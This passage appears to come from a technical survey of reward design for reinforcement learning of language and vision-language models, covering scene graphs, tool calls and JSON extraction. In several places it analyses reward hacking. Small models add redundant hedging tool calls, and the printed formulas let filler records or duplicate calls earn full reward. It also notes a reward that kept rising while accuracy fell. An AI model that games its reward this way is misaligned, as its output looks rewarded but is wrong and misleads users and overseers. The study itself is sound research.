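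On the HICO-DET benchmark, GRPO after SFT raised mAP only slightly, from 16.8 to 18.3 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 22.5 to 23.4 for Qwen3-VL-4B, and left Rex-Omni at about 25.3. These runs had only 40 GRPO steps. In longer runs without SFT, mAP was 13.3 with the full reward, 12.5 without the class and verb parts, and 9.6 without the box part. Removing the class and verb parts also removes the only penalty for invented interactions, but mAP alone isn't enough to determine whether the model invented more of them.

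### What restrains a reward based on recall

A scene graph describes an image more fully, with a box for each object and triples such as (person, riding, horse). Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Compile Scene Graphs with Reinforcement Learning*, trained R1-SGG to write such graphs, with a format reward and three versions of a recall reward. Hard Recall is the share of reference triples that the model finds with exact labels and an IoU above 0.5 for both boxes. A relaxed version gives partial credit for labels with similar meanings. Soft Recall also scores how closely the boxes overlap and gives separate credit for individual objects. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model on VG150, a standard dataset.

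| Reward | Recall | Recall averaged over relation types |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Recall | 23.8 | 11.4 |
| Hard Recall, relaxed | 24.1 | 9.6 |
| Soft Recall | 21.9 | 5.6 |

The paper calls Hard Recall sparse, but it pays for each triple found, so all three rewards are dense in the sense used here. The paper concludes that matching the test metric matters more than a smooth reward. The first column hardly supports this, since the relaxed version is slightly ahead, but the second column, which gives rare relations as much weight as common ones, does. Partial credit for similar labels may let a model earn reward by using frequent words like "on", though Soft Recall differs from Hard Recall in more than how it scores labels.

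Part of R1-SGG's improvement came from producing valid graphs. After SFT alone, 40% of the 7B model's outputs on VG150 were unusable and recall was 9.6. Fixing all of those outputs would have raised recall to about 16 if they had then scored as well as the rest, but GRPO raised it to 23.8. On PSG, another dataset, under 1% of outputs were unusable after SFT, and GRPO still raised recall from 24.7 to 43.5.

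These rewards divide by the size of the reference alone, so listing another relation can never lower them. The main limit on listing more relations is the cap of 1,024 tokens per output, since a graph cut off before its end loses the format reward. *SceneGraphVLM* (Makarov, Gizetdinov and Yudin, 2026) measured the precision of R1-SGG's relations, which R1-SGG leaves out, and compared it with that of its own model on PSG.

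| Model | Relation precision | Relation recall | Relation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-SGG | 0.105 | 0.364 | 0.158 |
| SceneGraphVLM after SFT | 0.272 | 0.194 | 0.213 |
| SceneGraphVLM after SFT and GRPO | 0.338 | 0.217 | 0.253 |

For relations, SceneGraphVLM's reward is

$$3R + P + 2F_1 - (1-P)^2$$

with similar terms for objects. Suppose the reference has ten relations and the model has listed ten, three of them correct. A further guess is then worth adding if its probability of being correct is above about 0.13. Plain F1 would put the threshold at 0.15, so despite its four terms, the formula treats extra relations much as F1 does. (*MeasHalu* takes a related approach to measurements in scientific papers: *MeasHalu* (2026) combines a reward for completeness with a penalty for misclassification.)

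Makarov and colleagues also removed images without reference relations, 1.9% of PSG's training set, so that the reward wouldn't encourage empty graphs. They removed such images from the test set too, so the scores don't show whether the model predicts relations when there are none. One version of Falcon Perception-HD made this kind of error with objects.

The two systems differ in size, base model and output format, so the table can't isolate the effect of the reward. It also doesn't show whether R1-SGG's surplus relations are correct. Makarov and colleagues treat them as hallucinations, whereas Chen, Wu and colleagues write that one output has richer relations than the reference. A recall reward penalizes neither true relations that the annotators missed nor invented ones, while a precision term penalizes both.

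Differences in wording explain little of the surplus. When a language model judged whether differing labels meant the same thing, R1-SGG's relation precision rose only from 0.105 to 0.117. Some of the remaining relations may have failed to match because their boxes were badly placed. Counting how many of the others are true would take a second round of annotation, like the one that turned DocRED into Re-DocRED.

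## Tool calls: partial credit for names and arguments against all-or-nothing scoring

A tool call with one mistake may be useless, because a program runs it exactly as written, whereas a list of relations with two mistakes is still mostly useful to a reader. Suppose a user asks for tomorrow's weather in Lyon in Celsius, and the reference call is `get_forecast(city="Lyon", day="tomorrow", unit="celsius")`. The call consists of a tool name, three argument names and three values. A model that writes `unit="fahrenheit"` gets six of these seven parts right, but the user gets the temperature in the wrong unit.

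Two papers from the spring of 2025 score this call differently. *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of 1 if the output follows the required format and the call matches the reference in its tool name and every argument, in any order. Everything else gets 0, including the call with the wrong unit. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) gives that call most of the credit.

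ToolRL's reward starts with the tool names. The first score, $r_{\text{name}}$, is the Jaccard overlap between the set of names in the reference and the set in the model's output. The program then pairs predicted calls with reference calls. Each pair $(g, p)$ earns the Jaccard overlap of its argument names, plus one point for every reference argument whose value the model reproduced exactly:

$$r_{\text{param}} = \sum_{(g,p)} \frac{|\text{keys}(g) \cap \text{keys}(p)|}{|\text{keys}(g) \cup \text{keys}(p)|} \qquad r_{\text{value}} = \sum_{(g,p)} \sum_{k \in \text{keys}(g)} \mathbb{1}\big[g[k] = p[k]\big]$$

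It chooses the pairing with the highest total, $R_{\max}$, and compares this with the best possible score for a reference with $|G|$ calls:

$$S_{\max} = 1 + |G| + \sum_{g \in G} |\text{keys}(g)| \qquad R_{\text{correct}} = 6\cdot\frac{R_{\max}}{S_{\max}} - 3$$

The result runs from −3 to 3, and a format reward adds 1 if all required fields appear in the right order. The Fahrenheit call gets 1 for the tool name, 1 for the argument names and 2 for the values. That is 4 of 5 possible points, so $R_{\text{correct}}$ is 1.8, compared with 3 for a perfect call. (GDPO, a variant of GRPO that the next section covers, reuses this reward.)

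### Coarser credit, lower scores

Qian and colleagues trained small models on 4,000 examples, using GRPO with four outputs per prompt. They compared their reward with three coarser versions. The first gives credit for tool names only if the whole set is right, and treats each call's argument names the same way. The second gives credit for a call's arguments only if all names and values match. The third is all-or-nothing for the complete set of calls. The table shows overall accuracy on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark that includes single calls, parallel calls, longer conversations and requests that no available tool can handle.

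| Model | Untrained | Original reward | Exact names | Exact arguments | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.4 | 46.2 | 40.7 | 37.7 | 36.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.1 | 44.1 | 39.8 | 38.6 | 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.0 | 53.0 | 52.1 | 51.4 | 51.4 |

The first two models scored 8 to 9.5 points lower with all-or-nothing scoring, and the third, Qwen2.5-3B, only 1.6 points lower. Before training, the first two wrote correct calls for 16% and 17% of the benchmark's synthetic prompts, and Qwen2.5-3B for 43%. This is consistent with the idea that exact match works poorly when the model rarely succeeds, though three models are limited evidence.

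With all-or-nothing scoring, the two models did worse on different skills. Qwen2.5-1.5B still wrote almost as many correct calls on the synthetic prompts (76.4% against 78.0%), but it became much worse at recognizing when no tool fits, falling from 56.4% to 12.2%. Llama-3.2-3B kept that ability but wrote far fewer correct calls (52.0% against 74.4%).

Some of the damage may have come from the scale of the reward rather than its coarseness. In a separate experiment, Qian and colleagues kept the detailed reward but shrank its range to between −1 and 1, so that correctness counted less relative to format. Qwen2.5-1.5B then scored 39.5 overall and recognized unsuitable tools in only 16.4% of cases, close to its results under all-or-nothing scoring. The researchers say the coarser versions left the rest of the calculation unchanged. If that includes $S_{\max}$, a fully correct weather call would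 score −1.8 instead of 3, just 1.2 above a completely wrong one, and the format reward of 1 would matter almost as much as the call's correctness.

### Where all-or-nothing scoring did better

Zhang and colleagues, mostly at NVIDIA, chose the strict reward because they wanted calls that work when executed. They also suspected that partial credit would encourage reward hacking, in which the model learns to get the format and other superficial features right instead of making correct calls. After training, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 84.8 on the single-turn part of BFCL, slightly ahead of GPT-4o at 84.0. The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 77.0 in the paper's main results but 67.5 in a later table, so it is unclear how much the model improved.

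They then tested two versions with partial credit. One gives 0.2 for a correct reasoning format even if the call is wrong, and the other adds 0.2 for the right tool name.

| Reward | Synthetic prompts | Real-world prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 89.3 | 80.4 | 84.8 |
| With credit for format | 87.8 | 79.6 | 83.7 |
| With credit for format and tool name | 88.5 | 76.6 | 82.6 |

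This comparison is direct, but it tests only a limited kind of partial credit. Neither version gives partial credit for correct arguments, which make up most of ToolRL's reward. If all outputs in a group have the right format and the right tool, rewards of 1 and 0.4 lead to the same advantages as 1 and 0, so the partial credit matters only in groups whose outputs differ in format or tool name. If no output in such a group is fully correct, training favors outputs with the right tool, regardless of their arguments.

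That could produce the kind of reward hacking the researchers suspect, but they show no examples of it and report only one result for each reward. Requiring the model to write out its reasoning mattered more than either kind of partial credit. Dropping that requirement from the all-or-nothing reward lowered the average to 81.9.

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Zhang and colleagues' reward improved their 0.5B and 1.5B models only slightly, and ToolRL's all-or-nothing reward did worst on models that started out weak. Zhang and colleagues also prepared about 70,000 examples, against ToolRL's 4,000, which gives training with a strict reward many more chances to produce groups with both right and wrong answers. A fair test would train the same model on the same data with each reward.

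### Arguments for the wrong tool

In *MATCH*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran that test and added a reward of their own. They object that ToolRL's formula gives credit for arguments even when the tool is wrong. Suppose the model calls `get_past_weather(city="Lyon", day="tomorrow", unit="celsius")`. It loses the point for the tool name and keeps the other four, so the reward is 1.8, the same as for the right tool with the wrong unit. The more arguments a call has, the less the choice of tool affects the reward.

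MATCH uses gating to prevent this. A reference call earns 0.4 if the model calls the right tool, another 0.3 if the argument names also match exactly, and the last 0.3 if all the values do too. A call to the wrong tool gets 0, and the Fahrenheit call gets 0.7. MATCH averages these scores over the reference calls and adds a small term for format.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on ToolRL's 4,000 examples, again with four outputs per prompt. They trained with each reward both on all the data and with a curriculum, which selects prompts near the model's current ability plus some harder ones. API-Bank, another tool-calling benchmark, has three levels of difficulty.

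| Reward | API-Bank, all data | BFCL, all data | API-Bank, curriculum | BFCL, curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 60.5 | 53.9 | 64.8 | 57.4 |
| ToolRL | 64.3 | 57.7 | 65.3 | 60.1 |
| MATCH | 66.7 | 59.6 | 72.2 | 62.9 |

ToolRL's reward beat all-or-nothing scoring in all four comparisons, by nearly four points on each benchmark when training used all the data. On API-Bank, all-or-nothing scoring without the curriculum even left the model slightly below its untrained score of 62.5. So a 7B model can benefit from partial credit too, at least with little data and small groups. (The BFCL scores here include long conversations, so they aren't comparable with the 84.8 above.)

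MATCH's reward beat ToolRL's by about two points on all the data, and by seven on API-Bank with the curriculum. The larger gap is probably not due to luck in a single run, because Liu and colleagues also trained with six other weightings of the reward's three parts, and all seven results on API-Bank were between 69.3 and 72.5, compared with 65.3 for ToolRL's reward.

It is less certain that the gate caused the improvement, because no run removes only the gate. MATCH also scores argument names and values more coarsely than ToolRL, since a call with nine of ten values right earns no more than one with none right. Going by Qian and colleagues' results, coarser scoring should have hurt performance. A version that gave credit for tool and argument names but never checked values reached 69.5 on API-Bank, which is also hard to reconcile with the importance of detailed scoring. This could be because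 the model already filled in most values correctly once it had chosen the right tool and argument names.

*ToolRLA* (Liu, 2026) isolates the effect of the reward more cleanly, but its evidence is weaker. Liu trained an assistant for financial advisers with a reward that multiplies scores for valid tool names, coverage of the required tools and accuracy of the arguments, so an invented tool name brings the product to 0. The share of faulty tool calls was 15% with this reward, 22% when the scores were added instead, and 21% with a binary reward. Partial credit therefore improved on all-or-nothing scoring only when the scores were multiplied. The paper has a single author, and the 500 test queries came from the company's own system, so others can't easily check the result.

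Later rewards also use this kind of gating. *CorrGRPO* (2026), which trains on ToolRL's data, counts arguments only if the function matches, and counts a value only if its argument name is right.

### What an extra call costs

ToolRL's formula also doesn't penalize repeated calls to a correct tool. Because the tool names form a set, a second call to `get_forecast` doesn't change $r_{\text{name}}$. The pairing ignores the leftover call, and $S_{\max}$ depends only on the reference. A model can therefore request the forecast once in Celsius and once in Fahrenheit and receive the full reward, even though only one unit is correct.

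Calling a second, different tool does lower the reward: $r_{\text{name}}$ drops from 1 to 0.5 and $R_{\text{correct}}$ from 3 to 2.4. But suppose the model is choosing between two tools that have no arguments in common, and the right one would need three arguments. Leaving out the right tool loses all five points, while adding a wrong one loses half a point. Adding the less likely tool therefore raises the expected reward if it has more than a 10% chance of being right. MATCH does not penalize surplus calls, whichever tool they use.

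This is an analysis of the printed formulas, and neither Qian and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report that their models exploited them. ToolRL's test on search questions shows little sign of such exploitation. With training, searches per question rose from 1.42 to 1.63 for the 7B model and fell from 1.77 to 1.32 for the 3B model. But the test allowed several rounds of searching, so it doesn't directly measure duplicate calls within one output.

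Paprunia, Kharidia and Doshi (2025), in *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning*, did see models hedge. In early experiments with models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, soft penalties left some reward for redundant calls, and the models added calls to cover themselves. The paper gives no figures for how often this happened. The remedy was to multiply the credit for names and arguments by

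$$\frac{\text{number of reference calls}}{\text{number of predicted calls}}$$

whenever the model makes too many calls, much as VLM-R1 does with boxes. If the request needs one call and the model can't decide between two unrelated candidates, listing both now earns half the credit for certain. With equal probabilities, a single guess earns the same on average, and if one candidate is more likely, naming only that one is better.

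Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, subtract a fixed amount instead:

$$r = \max\big(0,\ 0.2\,\text{format} + 0.3\,\text{names} + 0.5\,\text{arguments} - 0.1\,\text{extra calls}\big)$$

Here "names" is the share of reference calls that the program can pair with a predicted call to the same tool, and "arguments" is the average share of correct arguments in those pairs. Extra arguments lower a pair's score, and an output the program can't parse gets 0. When no tool fits, the reward is 1 for making no call and 0 otherwise.

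The table compares the five rewards on the weather request. It leaves out the credit for format and scales each reward so that a perfect call gets 1. In the last column, the model makes the correct call first and then repeats it with the wrong unit.

| Reward | Wrong unit | Wrong tool, right arguments | Both units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qian and colleagues | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
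| Liu and colleagues | 0.70 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Paprunia and colleagues | 0.81 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Laskar and colleagues | 0.79 | 0 | 0.88 |

Only Paprunia and colleagues' reward both gives partial credit and ranks the hedged answer below the single wrong call. With the fixed penalty of 0.1, a second candidate tool is worth adding if it has more than a 12.5% chance of being right.

### Budgets for longer tasks

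Repeating a tool call does more harm when the call changes something, such as a bank transfer, than when it only looks up the weather. In *Synthesize and Reward*, Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026) trained models on 20 working test services, such as a bank, a calendar and a shop, where each call changes what later calls will find. The main part of their reward is close to recall, since it measures how many of the reference steps the model completed in a valid order. They argue that such a reward encourages needless calls because it doesn't penalize them.

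They don't want to forbid all extra calls, because a model may have to look something up before it can act. Their penalty therefore begins only above a budget $B$:

$$r_{\text{efficiency}} = -0.5\cdot\frac{\max(0,\ n_{\text{calls}} - B)}{B} \qquad B = n_{\text{ref}} + \lceil 0.5\,n_{\text{ref}}\rceil$$

A task with four reference calls has a budget of six calls. The penalty for exceeding it has a weight of 0.15 in the total reward, so a seventh call lowers the reward by 0.0125, while completing one more of the four steps adds 0.125. The seventh call therefore raises the expected reward if it has more than a 10% chance of completing a step. A call to an irrelevant tool lowers the reward more, because another term rewards the share of calls whose tool appears in the reference.

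The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with and without the penalty, and once with a budget equal to the number of reference calls. τ²-bench and T-Eval are two other tests of tool use.

| Version | BFCL, multi-turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty with slack | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| No penalty | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Penalty without slack | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |

On the first two benchmarks, a strict penalty did worse than no penalty, which supports leaving room for lookups. But the differences are hard to interpret, because the same multi-turn score fell by 6.4 points when the researchers replaced the model that wrote their training conversations, and they describe that change as within noise. They also report accuracy rather than the number of calls. During training, the penalty shrank toward zero for three of the four models they tested, so those models did learn to stay closer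 to the budget, but how many needless calls they would have made without it is unknown.

### Reinforcement learning against copying the reference

SFT, which trains the model to copy correct calls, may be more useful than even a carefully built reward. Laskar and colleagues compared GRPO, using the reward above, with SFT on six Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Their SFT used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They trained on three collections of tool calls and on a mixture, then tested on each collection. A third method used half the data for SFT and the other half for GRPO.

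When the training and test examples came from the same collection, SFT was best in 15 of 18 settings, GRPO in 2 and the combination in 1. In the other 54 settings, which the paper counts as transfer, GRPO was best in 29, SFT in 19 and the combination in 6. GRPO beat SFT by less than one point on average in those 54 settings.

That average combines very different settings. In 18 of the 54, the model trained on the mixture, which contains examples from the test collection. In the paper's results for the other 36, where the training and test collections differ, GRPO alone came first 25 times. The margins also vary widely. Qwen3-1.7B, trained on Glaive and tested on xLAM, scored 72.8% with GRPO and 43.5% with SFT. Qwen3-4B, trained on ToolACE and tested on xLAM, scored 41.4% with GRPO and 75.5% with SFT, compared with 76.6% without any training.

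The reward may have held GRPO back on familiar data. The test counts an answer only if it reproduces every reference call, but an answer with one perfect call and the other missing gets a reward of 0.85. If the model adds the second call with the right tool and entirely wrong arguments, the reward falls to 0.75, because the argument score averages only over paired calls. Leaving out the second call therefore gives a higher expected reward unless the model would get more than 40% of that call's arguments right on average. Over half of xLAM's examples need several calls, and SFT led GRPO there by 2.9 to 6.4 points at every model size.

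An all-or-nothing reward would remove that incentive. Laskar and colleagues describe an option in their code to use one, modeled on Zhang and colleagues' reward, but report no results with it. They compare SFT with only one dense reward, so their results don't show whether a sparse reward would have done better or worse.

The comparison also depends on the SFT method. At 4 billion parameters, ordinary SFT, which updates all the weights, scored 80.4% on xLAM, 22.8% on ToolACE and 44.1% on Glaive. GRPO beat it on all three by 2.0 to 2.9 points, but SFT with LoRA beat GRPO. This may help explain why earlier papers favored reinforcement learning. In ToolRL, the 7B model scored 42.0 on BFCL before training, 36.5 after SFT on 4,000 examples and 58.4 after GRPO on the same examples. Zhang and colleagues found a much smaller gap on 5,518 examples, with reinforcement learning scoring 83.2 and SFT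 on written-out reasoning scoring 82.7.

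## JSON output: rewards for valid format and for correct content

A program has to parse a tool call or record before comparing it with a reference. One missing bracket can make parsing fail, however good the rest of the output is. Many developers therefore give a separate reward for output that parses.

The earlier record about Maria Keller has fields for person, employer, role and start date. A format reward may check whether the record parses as JSON, appears between the required tags and fits a schema. A schema describes the fields a record must have and the type of value that belongs in each. Here it might require these four fields, with a date in the last one, and forbid any other fields.

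Format rewards can give partial credit too. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) averages four checks: whether the output parses as written, parses after repair, has the right types in its required fields, and has no undeclared fields. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) uses the Jaccard overlap between the record's field names and the expected ones.

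None of these checks uses the source text, so a record with "unknown" in the first three fields and "2000-01" in the last would pass them all. The second paper acknowledges this problem with its own format rewards and uses another language model to judge whether the text is grounded in the prompt or is filler.

### Why format improves first

Format is usually easier to learn than content. With a fixed schema, the brackets and field names are the same for every prompt, while the correct values change.

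GRPO adds another reason, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. When the samples in a group differ only in format, as in the earlier example of the missing bracket, this division cancels the format weight, so a weight of 0.01 produces the same advantages as a weight of 1. As long as no sample gets any content right, format alone determines the update. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes the same effect with a different auxiliary reward for agents. Changing that reward's weight tenfold had no clear effect on the size of the advantages, and training collapsed at every weight tested.

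Content can still improve later in training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that short training on mathematics mainly strengthened formatting. When training continued for 2,000 steps beyond an apparent plateau, accuracy under a scorer that ignored format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%.

### Squaring the share of correct fields

Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SO-Bench*, tested how well models extract records from images. The benchmark has about 1,800 images, each with its own schema and an instruction from a user. The researchers, who work at Apple, also trained an internal model with 3 billion parameters, using the reward

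$$r = \begin{cases} -0.1 & \text{if the output is not valid JSON} \\ \alpha\, m^2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $m$ is the share of reference fields that the output matches. The factor $\alpha$ is 1 if the output fits the schema and 0.8 if it doesn't.

If $k$ of $n$ fields are correct, one more correct field adds

$$\frac{(k+1)^2 - k^2}{n^2} = \frac{2k+1}{n^2}$$

to the squared share. With ten fields, the first correct one adds 0.01, the sixth 0.11 and the tenth 0.19. Without squaring, each would add 0.10. The squared reward lies between that plain share and exact match. Feng and colleagues wanted the model to concentrate on outputs that were already nearly correct.

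Squaring also favors records whose fields are right or wrong together. Suppose an image shows two receipts, and the user is equally likely to mean either one. If the model copies every field from one receipt, its reward is either 1 or 0, for an average of 0.5. If it takes half the fields from each, half are always right, and the reward is 0.25. Without squaring, both answers would average 0.5, although the second mixes two purchases.

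The drawback is a weak signal on difficult images. Feng and colleagues compare the reward for each of 32 samples with the average of the others and don't divide by the standard deviation, so the size of a reward difference matters. Going from two correct fields to three adds 0.05 to the reward, while going from eight to nine adds 0.17.

| Training | Fits the schema | Fields correct | Whole record correct |
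|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 45.6 | 4.4 |
| RL on 14,000 examples | 72.0 | 47.1 | 4.9 |
| SFT on the same 14,000 | 81.3 | 54.9 | 6.5 |
| SFT on 50,000 others | 85.8 | 56.5 | 7.1 |
| SFT on 50,000, then RL on 14,000 | 86.6 | 56.9 | 6.9 |

Reinforcement learning raised schema validity by 13.3 points and field accuracy by only 1.5, although the reward doesn't favor the schema that heavily. For a record with five of ten fields correct, fitting the schema adds 0.05 to the reward, and a sixth correct field adds up to 0.11. Schema validity probably improved more because the schema was easier to learn, though some of the gain may have come from outputs that previously didn't parse at all. Turning one of those into a valid record with five correct fields adds 0.35.

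SFT on the same examples did better on every measure. Feng and colleagues suspect that a 3B model learns less from its own samples than from the frontier models' outputs that served as references. The model may also have trained for long enough to learn the format but not the content, since three passes over 14,000 examples in batches of 256 come to about 164 batches. SFT also teaches the model the references' wording, which matters because, as Feng and colleagues point out, the scorer often rejects answers that have the same meaning but different wording.

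The field score measures recall, so invented fields don't lower the reward unless they break the schema, in which case the model loses at most a fifth of its reward. Feng and colleagues list this as a limitation of the metric. They compared a dense reward with SFT but didn't test a sparse, all-or-nothing reward.

### Most of the reward for form

In *RL-Struct*, Hu and Wu (2025) gave format far more weight. They trained Qwen3-4B to write recipes as JSON, with fields for ingredients, steps and nutrition. Their reward is the sum of five terms.

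| Term | What it measures | Weight | Largest contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 1 if the output parses | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Structure | 1 if all required field names appear | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Format | 0.5 for a code block, 0.3 for marking it as JSON | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Correctness | F1 of the content | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Length | −0.1 if too short or too long | 0.1 | 0 |

A perfect answer gets 2.9 (the paper gives the maximum as 3.2, which doesn't follow from its weights). A well-formed recipe with entirely wrong content gets 2.4, or 83% of 2.9. Hu and Wu justify the format terms with the reward-shaping theorem of Ng and colleagues, but the theorem doesn't cover bonuses for a finished output.

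They also trained versions without one of the first three terms. The results are averages over three runs.

| Version | Parses | Structure correct | Content score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 72.1 | 65.4 | 80.0 |
| Full reward | 92.1 | 89.7 | 84.5 |
| Without validity | 68.3 | 85.2 | 83.0 |
| Without structure | 90.5 | 45.6 | 85.0 |
| Without format | 88.2 | 87.1 | 84.2 |

The validity and structure terms mostly improved validity and structure, respectively. Without the validity term, more outputs passed the structure check than parsed as JSON, so the check evidently accepts invalid JSON. The content score, which combines F1 with a rating from GPT-4-Turbo, hardly changed in any version. Hu and Wu never removed the correctness term, so it is unclear whether it caused the rise from 80.0 to 84.5.

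This is weak evidence in any case. Training used only about 500 samples, and the limitations section lists as missing a comparison that appears in the results table.

Validity rose in the first 100 steps, and content improved mostly afterwards. Hu and Wu attribute this order partly to their reward weights. But models also learn the easier goal first when the weights are equal. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found this in *GDPO*, where they rewarded a model for correct and short answers to mathematics problems. The model reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its accuracy fell at first.

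### Different outputs with the same advantage

Adding the terms also hides which of them contributed to an output's reward. In the next table, format is 1 if a record fits the schema, and content is 1 if all its values are right. The third record has the right values but includes a field that the schema forbids.

| Record | Format | Content | Sum | Advantage from the sum | Each term normalized separately |
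|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

GRPO gives the first three records the same advantage, although only the third has the right values. It can also give the same advantages to groups with different rewards. In a group of two samples, the rewards might be 0 and 1 if one sample is better only in format, and 0 and 2 if it is better in both format and content. The advantages are −1 and +1 in both cases.

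GDPO, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, normalizes each term within the group before adding:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

It then rescales the sums over the whole batch, which keeps their proportions. Record 3 now gets the largest advantage because correct content was rarer than correct format in its group. In the groups of two, the advantages before rescaling are ±1 when one output is better only in format and ±2 when it is better in both format and content.

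GDPO can still give the same advantage to outputs with different scores. The paper gives an example of three outputs that score (1, 1, 0) on one reward term and (0, 0, 1) on the other, and states that GDPO would give them nonzero advantages. With equal weights, the advantages would all be zero, because the two sets of normalized scores are exact opposites and cancel.

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling with ToolRL's data and rewards. The correctness reward ranges from −3 to 3, and the format reward from 0 to 1. Their results are averages over five runs.

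| Model and method | Accuracy on BFCL | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untrained | 17.9 | 4.7 |
| GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3 | 0.0 |
| GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 31.9 | 58.4 |
| GRPO | 39.2 | 81.6 |
| GDPO | 40.9 | 82.2 |

GDPO's gains over GRPO are modest, and smaller for the larger model. GDPO also gives the format reward more weight relative to the correctness reward, because it puts their one-point and six-point ranges on the same scale. A GRPO run with a heavier format weight would have shown how much this change contributed. ToolRL ran a similar test by shrinking the range of the correctness reward, and accuracy fell, so the change in weight alone probably doesn't explain the gains.

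In the third row, the model never learned the format, which fits the earlier argument about weights. Without the division, a group whose outputs differ only in format produces small advantages, while differences in correctness can produce advantages six times as large.

GDPO hasn't worked for everyone. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about training runs on one or a few GPUs, lists it as an idea that failed.

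Separate normalization can also keep a reward term influential when the model already scores near its maximum. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore multiplies each term's weight by a factor that shrinks as the term's average reward approaches the maximum. In the simplest version, the factor is the gap between the average and the maximum, divided by the term's range. The next table applies this factor to four records, assuming that the batch has the same average scores as the group.

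| Format | Content | Advantage from the sum | Normalized separately | With the discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.56 | +0.04 | −0.07 |
| 1 | 0.6 | +0.93 | +0.58 | +0.14 |
| 1 | 0.4 | +0.19 | −0.49 | −0.28 |
| 0 | 0.9 | −1.67 | −0.13 | +0.21 |

The last record has the best content. It ranks last under the sum, third under GDPO and first with the discount. In mathematics runs with rewards for correctness, length and format, the discount beat GDPO in eight of ten comparisons. Average accuracy over five test sets rose by 1.8 points for a 7B model and 1.3 points for a 3B model. Each result comes from a single run. The discount also applied to the length reward, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from discounting the format reward.

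Whether the last record should rank first depends on the program that receives it. If the program rejects any record that breaks the schema, this one is worthless and the plain sum ranked it correctly.

### Adding a format term or gating on it

A developer can withhold credit for content until the format is right, or withhold the format bonus until the content is right. The table compares both kinds of gating with simple addition and with the rewards from SO-Bench and RL-Struct, for three records with ten reference fields. Each reward is scaled so that a perfect record gets 1.

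| Reward | Fits the schema, all values wrong | Fits the schema, half the values right | All values right, one forbidden field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format plus content | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Content only if the format is right | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Format bonus only if all content is right | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Feng and colleagues | 0 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Hu and Wu | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

Under addition, filler earns as much as a record with all the right values and one forbidden field. Both gates remove the reward for filler. (In Sun's relation extraction reward, a similar gap let an output of self-loops earn 0.125.)

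The clearest comparison of adding and gating in these papers concerns length rather than format. Liu and colleagues trained a 7B reasoning model with a bonus for staying under 4,000 tokens. Reducing the bonus's weight to a half had little effect. Giving the bonus only for correct answers raised accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO and from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO. However, the share of answers over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3% with GDPO and from 2.1% to 29.2% with GRPO.

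The evidence on tool calls supports the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues' model scored about a point lower when they added credit for correct format to an all-or-nothing reward, and ToolRLA made fewer faulty calls when it multiplied its scores instead of adding them. Verma also recommends gating the reward on correctness when a model exploits a reward with several terms, and mentions a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

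It is less clear how strict a gate should be. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) shows that multiplying the task reward by another term amounts to gating when the task reward is 0 or 1. When the task reward was graded, multiplication worked better than hard thresholds, which led to overly short answers. By contrast, *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026) trained a model to write programs that solve optimization problems and found that requiring feasible solutions provided a useful signal that a graded penalty didn't replace.

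A gate can also leave a weak model without a training signal. If almost no output parses, a reward that counts content only when the format is valid will be 0 for most groups. If the content is almost never fully correct, a format bonus that requires correct content will rarely teach the format. SFT beforehand helps with both problems. So does a small penalty for invalid output, like the one in SO-Bench, because it gives valid records a higher reward than invalid ones even when no field is correct.

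### The same answers at 3.5% and 43.4%

When a model learns format first, a test that requires the format can make this look like a gain in ability. Fu (2026), in *Hints, Critics, and Teachers*, encountered this problem before training. To find hard problems for a vision-language model, Fu had Qwen2-VL-2B answer 52,964 visual mathematics problems eight times each. Under the training reward, which accepted only answers written as "Answer: X", 3.5% of the outputs were correct, but 43.4% were correct when scored by meaning.

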